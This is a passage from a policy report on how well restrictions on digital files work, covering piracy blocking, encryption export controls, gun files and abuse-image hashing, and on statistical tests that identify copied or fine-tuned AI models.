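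Publishers can have pirated files removed without closing the site that hosts them. Reimers (2016), in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, studied a private company that searched for pirated e-books, demanded their removal and had search engines drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15 percent. The company did not need to find every copy, because someone who searches for a novel and finds only dead links may well buy it if it is on sale for a few dollars.

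### Blocking one site, then 19, then 53

A site in another country may be out of reach for the police, but a court can order local internet providers to block it. The files stay online, and people can get round the block by using a different pirate site, a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

British courts ordered blocks on piracy sites in three rounds of different sizes, which let Danaher and colleagues compare weak and strong versions of the same measure. The orders covered six internet providers with 98 percent of the market. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then Britain's most popular pirate site with a reported 3.7 million users, in May 2012. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

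A market research company supplied records of which websites its volunteers visited. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people over seven months. Since the blocks applied to practically everyone, the study used a version of difference-in-differences that compares people by how much they had used the blocked sites. Someone who had visited those sites 50 times a month lost much more than someone who had visited twice, and someone who had never visited lost nothing. If the blocks had an effect, behaviour should have changed most among the heaviest users.

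| | May 2012: 1 site | November 2013: 19 sites | November 2014: 53 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up on torrent sites | Down on cyberlockers, no fall on torrent sites | Down |
| VPN use | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Use of paid streaming by affected users | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

The 2012 block of The Pirate Bay cut visits to the site but did little to reduce piracy. The site's heaviest users went from 231 visits a month to 12, but their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Poort and colleagues (2014) found a similar result in the Netherlands, where blocking the site produced no lasting fall in piracy.

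In 2014, each additional monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites was associated with a 1.04 percent increase in their later use of paid services, beyond what would have happened anyway. When the study counted only people present in all seven months, the figure was 1.69 percent. For someone who had made six and a half visits a month, these estimates compound to increases of about 7 and 12 percent, which is also the range for affected users as a whole.

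These changes are small in absolute terms. Affected users visited paid services only 2.4 times a month after the blocks, so the increase was one extra visit every four to six months. Across Britain, that increase implies 44,000 to 60,000 more subscribers, or 2 to 3 percent of Netflix's British growth that year. The 122 heaviest users also kept pirating, with an average of 62 visits a month to other pirate sites, down from 179.

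The raw averages also show a less consistent pattern than the estimates. Paid visits by the 122 heaviest users rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a month, but people who had made between 5 and 50 visits to the blocked sites increased their paid use by less than people who had hardly visited them. Volunteers joined and left during the study, so the averages before and after describe partly different people. The model corrects for this by comparing each person with themselves, but the result would be more convincing if the raw averages showed the same pattern.

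The effect on piracy is less certain than the effect on paid viewing. Heavy users' visits to the unblocked pirate sites were already falling before November 2014, which violates the parallel-trends assumption. The drop after the blocks was much larger than the earlier decline, so Danaher and colleagues conclude that the blocks reduced piracy, but they do not estimate by how much. For 2013 they had data on only ten groups of users, and under their most cautious test the rise in paid viewing falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

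There are two possible explanations for why blocking more sites worked better. A large wave of blocks might frighten people by making the authorities look serious, or it might make piracy more trouble. Most pirates already know another site if one is blocked, but if 19 or 53 are blocked, they have to find a new one, learn how it works and risk a virus. The 2013 results favour the second explanation. Fear should have reduced visits to both cyberlockers and unblocked torrent sites. Visits fell at the cyberlockers, which people had reached through the blocked link sites, but not at the torrent sites, which those links did not lead to.

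A later experiment supports this. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019) changed the order of search results for randomly chosen users, and more people watched films legally when pirate links were further down the page. A little extra searching was enough to change what some users did, even though nobody had threatened or blocked them.

The British study followed people for only three months after each wave, so the gains may have faded as pirates found new sites they trusted. Its authors' research initiative at Carnegie Mellon University receives unrestricted gifts from the American film industry's trade association, although the sponsor had no control over the work. Smith and Telang also worked on the iTunes study, and Smith on the Megaupload one, so much of the favourable evidence comes from a small group of researchers. However, they also found that the 2012 block failed, which is not a result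 a sponsor would want.

More recent French figures from Arcom show a 70 percent fall in visits to pirate sites, but illegal IPTV, which delivers pirated television channels over the internet, continues to grow (Legouge, 2026, *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %*).

### Blocking the wrong websites

The British providers blocked sites by name. When a customer's computer looked up the numerical address of a pirate site, it got no answer. This does little harm to other websites but is easy to evade. Blocking the address itself is harder to evade, but it can also block hundreds of unrelated websites that share the address, especially if they use a company such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many sites.

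In 2024 Italy introduced Piracy Shield, mainly to protect live football. Copyright owners enter the addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers have to block them within 30 minutes. Speed matters because a stream is worth little once the match is over, but half an hour leaves little time to check the request. In October 2024 the system blocked an address that Google Drive used for downloads. *90th Minute* (Sommese et al., 2025) found that the blocks had cut off hundreds of legitimate websites, and many of their owners probably didn't know why. The illegal streamers moved to new addresses, while the old ones stayed blocked for whoever rented them next.

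In February 2025, Spanish internet providers began blocking shared Cloudflare addresses during football matches, under a court order obtained by the league, LaLiga. Along with the pirate streams, the blocks took shops, software projects and personal websites offline at weekends.

One possible remedy comes from France, where the Conseil d'État confirmed in July 2026 that Arcom can order technical companies such as Cloudflare to block sites (Musset 2026, *Le Conseil d'État tranche*). Cloudflare can tell apart the sites behind a shared address, so it can block one without blocking the others. An order to the company nearest the violation is usually more precise, provided the court can reach that company.

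### Cox v. Sony

American record companies tried to make an internet provider act by holding it liable for its customers' piracy. They hired a firm called MarkMonitor to look for people sharing their music. In about two years it sent Cox Communications, a large internet provider, 163,148 notices identifying customers' internet addresses (IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict* (2026)). Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 because it had kept serving customers whose addresses appeared repeatedly in the notices.

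US copyright law allows a jury to award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work. *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (Stohr, 2026) reports that an appeals court threw out the sum but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The court considered it enough that Cox kept providing internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe.

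On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion (Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026)). Under the opinion, a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company "induced the infringement" or that its service is "tailored to that infringement". Cox had not promoted piracy, and it sold ordinary internet access, which has many lawful uses.

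The two rules come from older cases. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people taped on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had encouraged piracy, for instance by marketing its software to former Napster users.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other grounds for liability without good reason. She warned that the decision undermines a bargain Congress made in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects online companies from liability for their users' infringement if they meet certain conditions, such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that faces almost no risk of liability has little reason to keep meeting those conditions.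 Thomas answered that the protections are a defence, and that failing to qualify for them doesn't make anyone liable.

Sotomayor is probably right about the incentive. But the record companies wanted Cox to impose a harsh penalty, because cutting off a connection takes the internet away from everyone in the household, regardless of who downloaded the songs. The ruling leaves Congress free to write a narrower duty. Thomas observed that when Congress wants one party to be liable for another's infringement, it usually says so expressly. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies, online shops and social networks over what their users do. But the decision covers only copyright, so it would not prevent a law that made hosts or cloud companies responsible for a forbidden model once they knew about it.

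### When people have something legal to switch to

Television companies have raised and lowered piracy of their programmes by changing where people could get them legally, without suing or blocking anyone. When the American network NBC took its programmes off iTunes in December 2007, piracy of them rose by about 11 percent relative to piracy of programmes from ABC, CBS and Fox. After ABC put its programmes on the streaming service Hulu, people pirated them less. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that the spread of Spotify reduced music piracy, although it also replaced some paid downloads.

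A legal service makes piracy less attractive because the pirate gains only the extra benefit of pirating over using the service. Suppose a pirated film is worth $5 to someone. If there is no legal way to see it, $2 worth of searching and worry will not deter them. If a legal service offers the same film and leaves them $4 better off after paying, piracy gains them only $1 more, so the same $2 of trouble is enough to deter them. In the condition for deterrence, *p* × *f* + *c* > *g*, a good substitute reduces *g*, so a small *c* can be enough to deter piracy.

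This also makes it harder to draw a lesson from the British blocks, because the number of blocked sites was not the only thing that changed between the failure and the successes. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the block on The Pirate Bay, and people visited paid services more by late 2013. Blocking 53 sites in early 2012 might have sent most pirates to unblocked pirate sites, since few of them knew of a legal service they liked.

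The increases in sales after the Megaupload shutdown, the e-book takedowns and the larger British blocks therefore all depended on a lawful substitute. They are a reasonable guide to what enforcement could do about unpaid licence fees for AI models, or about people who download a forbidden model just to write emails or code, because lawful models do the same work. But for offenders who want exactly what the law forbids, they are a poor guide. Someone looking for a model that makes sexual images of children can't switch to a legal version, so making these models harder to get will deter only people who did not want one much.

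Other findings do not depend on whether a legal substitute exists. When only one site closed, pirates moved to another. Swedes stopped worrying about a law that was hardly ever enforced, and Italian blocks hit innocent websites that shared an IP address with a pirate site. There is no reason to expect these problems to be milder when the forbidden file has no legal equivalent. Movement to other sites may well be worse, because people who keep looking have no legal option to settle for.

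## What happened when governments restricted encryption code, gun files and abuse images?

Governments have also restricted files to prevent harm rather than to protect sellers' revenue. The United States restricted encryption software in the 1990s, several American states now restrict designs for 3D-printed guns, and almost every country restricts sexual images of children. None of these efforts has removed the files from circulation. The restrictions on abuse images have held up best, because hardly any government or company defends the material and the public has no lawful use for it.

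### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, so the government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Americans could use any encryption software at home, but the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explains that putting a program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export.

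In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported it, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging anyone. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies already distributed.

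The rules also required a licence for source code on a floppy disk but not for the same code on paper. The government did reserve the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

A company that exported encryption software without a licence was almost certain to be caught, because it had an address, a product to support and foreign customers to invoice. When a company applied for a licence, officials assessed whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the President. Courts almost never reviewed a refusal, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999).

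Many companies therefore sold foreigners a weaker version that officials would approve, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. By 1997, a graduate student using a network of university computers could find the right one in a few hours. Netscape's American browser used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. A bank in Paris that bought its software legally got the weak version, even though drug smugglers could download PGP, which was much stronger.

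The controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined adversaries, but they still helped the intelligence agencies. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so delaying strong encryption in commercial products probably kept a lot of foreign traffic readable for several years.

The controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him that he needed a licence for the program, for a paper describing the method and for a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one.

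Programmers write and read *source code*, which another program must translate into *object code*, the machine's own instructions, before a computer can run it. The majority held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code also controls a computer, but the majority did not think that having some practical function was enough to remove the protection.

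They then treated the licence as a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get permission before speaking. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, because an official can silence people without ever having to justify it. Under a 1965 Supreme Court case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, a licensing scheme for speech needs three safeguards:

1. Any restraint before a decision must be brief, with a fixed limit.
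2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must carry the burden of proof.

The export rules failed the first two, and the majority did not need to decide whether the third applied. The majority also did not decide whether object code is speech.

The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). American companies had complained for years that the rules cost them foreign sales. The litigation added pressure, but no final judgment forced the government to loosen the rules.

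Two other appeals courts took up the question around the same time. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's suit over encryption programs he wanted to post on his website, the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected. But it allowed for *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the government can restrict speech if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied that standard to a program for unlocking DVDs and upheld the ban on distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did.

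### Gun files

In July 2018 the Attorney General of New Jersey threatened to sue Defense Distributed, a Texas company, unless it stopped making files for printing guns available to the state's residents. One of the company's designs, the Liberator, is a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number, so police cannot trace it. The company took the files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who did not have a manufacturer's licence.

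Defense Distributed went back online in 2020. It now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence, according to the court opinion attached to its *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). One state's threat changed how a hostile company in another state did business. The threat had less effect on the supply of files, because other people publish them without screening.

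The company also challenged the law, arguing that all computer code is speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected that argument. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that code can be speech, but only if the use that the law restricts communicates ideas. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she observed that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, and nobody has a constitutional right to do it. The court told judges to consider five things:

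- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because it had described its files too vaguely for the judges to apply this test and had turned down a chance to add details. The court never decided whether gun files are speech, so the title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by lawyers for a gun control group, overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since the court accepted that some code qualifies as speech.

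In August, Defense Distributed asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey had chosen not to respond, but the Court asked it to, which usually means that at least one justice is interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

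State laws differ. In 2026 New Jersey also banned unlicensed people from possessing files for 3D-printed guns, and Washington passed a law that covers both the files and the machines (Stateline, *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*). Colorado banned printing guns but not sharing the designs, because the governor had threatened to veto an earlier bill that did both (Coltrain, The Denver Post). Someone in New Jersey who wants a file can therefore get it from a person in a state where sharing it is legal.

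Prosecutors have concentrated on large distributors. In February 2026, California and San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation and three named men, alleging that they distributed gun code unlawfully and promoted illegal manufacture (California Attorney General, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*). In New York, investigators found hundreds of weapon designs on Thingiverse, one of the largest sites for sharing 3D designs (ABC News, 2025). Thingiverse then cracked down. The Manhattan prosecutors behind the effort wanted to make the files as hard as possible to find, though they did not expect to eradicate ghost guns, the common name for guns without serial numbers (Tom's Hardware, *Ghost gun proliferation spurs crackdown at Thingverse*).

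Everytown, the gun control group, expects determined lawbreakers to keep finding copies of gun files, so it recommends controls on 3D printers. A file is harmless until someone prints it, and printer makers are easier to find than people who share files. New York passed the first such law in May 2026. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* would require printers to check every design and refuse any that would produce a gun or an illegal part. The state may build a restricted library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, for developers to test their software on. Selling a printer without this blocking technology would carry a $5,000 penalty.

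Neither New York's mandate nor a similar one in California is certain to take effect. New York does not have to issue rules if its expert group finds the technology infeasible. California's law, enacted in September, depends on a standard from the industry body ASTM International, and if ASTM has not published one by July 2029, the state can stop checking for it (CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026)).

People disagree about how well software can recognise a gun part. In *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), a manager at Physna, which develops shape-matching software, calls the software mature and ready for the job. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but told Lieb that "it's not going to work". The digital rights group EFF points out that people can alter a design or split it into pieces that look innocent. A stricter filter would catch more of these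 but would also block harmless pipes and wall hooks. The laws also would not change the more than 3 million printers that already exist.

It is hard to tell whether any of the file bans have reduced gun crime. According to Lieb, police sent the federal government reports of about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and about 27,500 in 2023. People can build such guns from kits as well as print them, and the Justice Department did not say how many were printed.

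### Abuse images

Sexual images of children are illegal in nearly every country. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect them, because making them requires the abuse of a child. In 1990 it let states punish people for possessing them at home. Governments therefore didn't face the long fight over speech that they had with encryption.

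Companies find most known abuse images by computing *hashes* (short strings of numbers) from users' files and comparing them with lists of the images' hashes. An ordinary hash identifies only exact copies, because changing one pixel gives a completely different hash. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid therefore developed PhotoDNA, which computes a *perceptual hash* from what the picture looks like. It shrinks the picture, removes the colour, divides the picture into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. A resized or slightly edited copy gives nearly the same numbers, and the software reports a match if the difference between the two hashes is below a set threshold.

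A looser threshold catches more edited copies but also more innocent pictures. If a service checks a billion innocent pictures a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it produces a thousand false alarms, so someone has to check the matches. Child protection organisations maintain the lists of hashes, and a company can use them without having the images. But the method can't detect an image that nobody has added to a list, including one an offender has just made with AI. A provider's servers also can't check pictures in messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt.

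American law requires online companies to report abuse images they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but does not require them to search for them. One reason is that if the government ordered the searches, courts might treat the companies as its agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant as unconstitutionally obtained. The system therefore depends heavily on companies choosing to search, and most large ones do.

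NCMEC's reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025 (*The Work Never Stops*, 2026). Reports from online companies contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos, according to NCMEC. Most related to suspected abuse material.

These numbers measure how much companies found and reported, not how much abuse material exists or how many children suffered abuse. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against reading them as a measure of prevalence. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began to let companies bundle reports about the same viral content (Fight the New Drug, a campaign group). Reports of online enticement and child sex trafficking rose in the first half of 2025. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) acknowledges that much of the increase came from a 2024 law that made companies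 report more kinds of offence.

Europe provides the clearest evidence that the number of reports depends on scanning as well as offending. In December 2020, a change in privacy law removed the legal basis for voluntary scanning in the European Union, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption (NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*). More than half of the offenders are very unlikely to have stopped for those months. The EU extended the exemption twice, but it has now ended, so European reports may fall again even if offending does not.

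Police also cooperate across borders more than copyright owners ever did. NCMEC passes reports to police in the countries concerned, and Interpol runs a shared database that helps investigators identify victims. In 2018 American, British and South Korean investigators took down Welcome to Video, a dark-web site whose operator lived in South Korea. They traced customers' bitcoin payments, sent leads to 38 countries and had announced 337 arrests by October 2019. Such an operation works because the conduct is a crime in each country that receives a lead.

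### What made the difference

| | Encryption code | Gun files | Abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the file | Banks, companies, researchers and private citizens, as well as criminals and foreign governments | Hobbyists and gun-rights supporters, as well as people who cannot legally buy a gun | Offenders |
| How authorities found violations | Licence applications and open publication | Searches of public websites and seized guns | Automatic matching, company reports and police work |
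| Who cooperated | American software companies, reluctantly | Some states and websites | Nearly all governments and most large online companies |
| What American courts allowed | Some limits on code, but two appeals courts protected source code | New Jersey's ban stands for now; whether the files are speech is undecided | Bans on distribution and possession |

Cooperation probably explains more of the difference than technology does. Software could match copies of PGP or the Liberator as easily as it matches photographs, and exact copies even more easily. But a company that scanned for PGP in 1995 would have been targeting its own customers' security software, which many of them had good reasons to use.

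Most open-weight models resemble encryption code more than abuse images, because millions of people use them for ordinary work and governments disagree about whether to restrict them. A ban on every model above a certain level of ability would probably restrict companies that follow the law, while people who ignored it kept their copies. A model altered to produce abuse images has no lawful users to defend it, so hosts and foreign police are much more likely to help remove it.

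### Is publishing weights protected speech?

No American court has settled whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. The case against protection starts with the fact that people cannot read weights. A programmer can learn a method from Bernstein's source code, but someone who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a limit on sharing dangerous ones is aimed at what they do. Courts have upheld such limits even on source code, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program.

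Another essay in Lawfare makes the opposing argument that language models are built out of expression and produce it, so they have a claim to count as "pure speech". If they do, a law restricting them would face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to choose the least restrictive means. The essay accepts that its claim is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems.

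The Third Circuit's five questions mostly favour the government. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, and most people who download them want a working tool. The publisher's best argument is that researchers also exchange weights to study how models work, as cryptographers exchanged code. That argument is stronger for a university that publishes a small experimental model than for a company that releases a commercial product. The essay's argument about expression is weaker, because a printing press also produces speech, and a safety rule for presses would not ordinarily face strict scrutiny. The argument about expression is stronger against a law that restricts a model because of the opinions in its answers.

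A licensing scheme for model weights could raise First Amendment problems even if weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that because the status of weights is unclear, any scheme that licenses them should include First Amendment protections from the start.

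The Bernstein case suggests some protections that a law licensing AI models could include. The law would define the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal, so that officials could not reject a model because they disliked its developer or its politics. Officials would have to decide by a fixed date, and a developer could quickly challenge a refusal in court. These rules are sensible for a licensing agency whether or not model weights are speech, and they would burden the agency much less than having a court strike down the whole scheme.

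*Freedman*'s third safeguard, which would make the agency go to court and prove the danger each time, would be harder to accept, because the agency might lose on a model whose risks were serious but uncertain. The Ninth Circuit mentioned a national security exception to the rule against prior restraints, but it covers only publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Evidence about a model would rarely meet that standard, whether the government was trying to show that it was dangerous or the developer that it was safe. American law normally handles such doubt by letting people publish and punishing them later if they broke the law, but by then strangers would already have downloaded the model's weights.

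## Can a forbidden model be recognised after it has been copied and changed?

Software can usually recognise a copied model after fine-tuning or compression, provided it can read the copy's weights. Tests that see only a model's answers make more mistakes, and no test reaches a model that someone runs privately at home. Which test an agency needs depends on the rule it is enforcing, because different rules turn on different questions:

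- Is this the same file as a forbidden one?
- Is it derived from a forbidden model?
- Is it dangerous in itself, whoever made it?

Whether a model is the same file as a forbidden one, whether it is derived from one, and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and their answers can differ for a single model. A compressed copy of a forbidden model is a new file but still a derivative. A clinic's fine-tune of a forbidden model is also a derivative, but it may be harmless. A weapons model that someone trained from scratch is dangerous even though it isn't derived from another model.

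### Exact copies

A hub can check the hash of every uploaded file against a list of hashes of forbidden files, as companies do with known abuse images. Two different files practically never share a modern hash, so a match almost certainly means the file is forbidden. The method catches people who upload the original files again, as some did with WizardLM 2.

A fine-tuned or compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so hash matching misses it. Hash matching also misses a copy that someone converted to another file format for ordinary reasons. Comparing weights can catch such copies, much as perceptual hashes catch edited photographs.

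Lawmakers should therefore be careful with words like "identical". In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) review the law on intimate images made without consent (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They describe the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies" of the image. The same wording in a law on models would probably cover only copies that a hash can find.

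### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that checks for this similarity without downloading the whole model. The tool reads short blocks of weights at fixed positions, so it samples any two models of the same shape at the same points. It then calculates the *cosine similarity* of the two samples, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.

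A compressed copy of Mistral-7B, with about four bits per weight, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte file to get this result. It can also analyse a *merge*, a model made by blending the weights of several others. For one merge, it estimated the proportions to within 0.011 of the published values.

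The tool needs the copy's weights and a sample of the suspected parent model's weights. Heavily altering the copy's weights can defeat the tool, and it can't detect distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so the tool reports intermediate results as unresolved.

A similarity score between two models means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

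### A provenance test, step by step

A *provenance test* is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another, with a built-in comparison to unrelated models. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training it. The null hypothesis in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is that the two models started from separate random numbers. This is false for a model made by fine-tuning another, because fine-tuning starts from the other model's finished weights.

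Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *hidden units*, small calculators that each have their own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary. Unit 500 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 500 in another unless the two models share a starting point. The test uses this in five steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compute the cosine similarity between every unit in one and every unit in the other.
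2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure whether the partners sit in the same positions, using the Spearman correlation *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's.
4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the chance that independent models would give a correlation at least this high.
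5. Combine the p-values from all *L* layers by Fisher's method, which compares −2Σ ln *p* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

Suppose a layer has five units. If units 1 to 5 in one model pair with units 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in the other, the squared distances add up to 4 and *r* is 0.8. If they pair with 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the sum is 22 and *r* is −0.1, which looks like a random shuffle. Five units are too few to prove much either way, but the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 11,008 units in each of its 32 layers. With that many units, even a correlation of 0.05 in a single layer would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries.

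Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs from 21 models with this design. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer's usual number format. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

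Pairs of unrelated models did not give low p-values. Llama 2 and the original LLaMA gave p-values of 0.60 on one version of the test and 0.25 on another, so they count as independent even though Meta made both. A ban on LLaMA and its derivatives would therefore not have covered Llama 2.

A p-value is the chance of seeing at least this much similarity between two independent models, not the probability that an uploader is innocent. Researchers often use a threshold of 1 in 20, but the gap here is so wide that an agency could require one in a trillion and still catch every related pair in this sample.

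The p-values are exact only under certain assumptions about training, and someone can rearrange a model's weights afterwards without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test that matches the two models' units twice, using two linked parts of each layer, and checks whether the matches agree. It separated related from unrelated pairs of models just as cleanly, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also traced the layers of two small Llama 3.2 models to the larger model that Meta had cut down to make them. But its error rate is supported by experiments, not proof, and a determined opponent may try changes that the researchers didn't test.

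The Mistral result for compressed copies is encouraging but covers only one model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) compares how models process an input internally and reports that this method still works after compression, merging and deliberate attempts to defeat it.

### Parents and siblings

Two models can be related without either deriving from the other. If a forbidden model is a fine-tune of Llama 2, the independence test links it to every lawful fine-tune of Llama 2, because they all share a starting point. An agency that treated each match as a forbidden derivative would take down all of these lawful models.

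*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models came first. The changes that lead from a parent to two separate children point in largely unrelated directions, but the changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child overlap, because both undo that child's own training. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent.

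On 176 language models, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3 percent of decisions about known parent–child pairs. It was less accurate at telling such pairs from siblings, averaging 82.4 percent over the two kinds of pair. That is accurate enough to help an investigator decide where to look, but far too low for automatic takedowns.

### Judging a model by its answers

If a company offers a model only over the internet, an investigator can send it prompts but cannot read its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They give the suspect model and its possible parent the same few thousand prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then compare the suspect in the same way with *control models*, which resemble the possible parent but are not ancestors of the suspect.

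The test reports a derivative only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more than with every control. A standard correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall chance of a fluke at 5 percent. For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 36 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 33 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so it counts as significant.

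But a real similarity doesn't always come from copying. Two medical models may answer alike because their developers trained them on the same textbooks. Using more prompts makes such false matches more likely, because the test then detects slight resemblances unrelated to copying. Poor controls also make them more likely. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 percent of the derivatives reported in one set of models were real.

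The test was applied to more than 600 small models, each with at most 4 billion weights. With full sets of controls, 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged as derivatives were in fact derivatives (its *precision*), and it found 80 to 90 percent of all derivatives (its *recall*).

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that a suspected copy shares with the original model. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give, and still gives it when the options are reordered. In one example, a fine-tuned version gave the original's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

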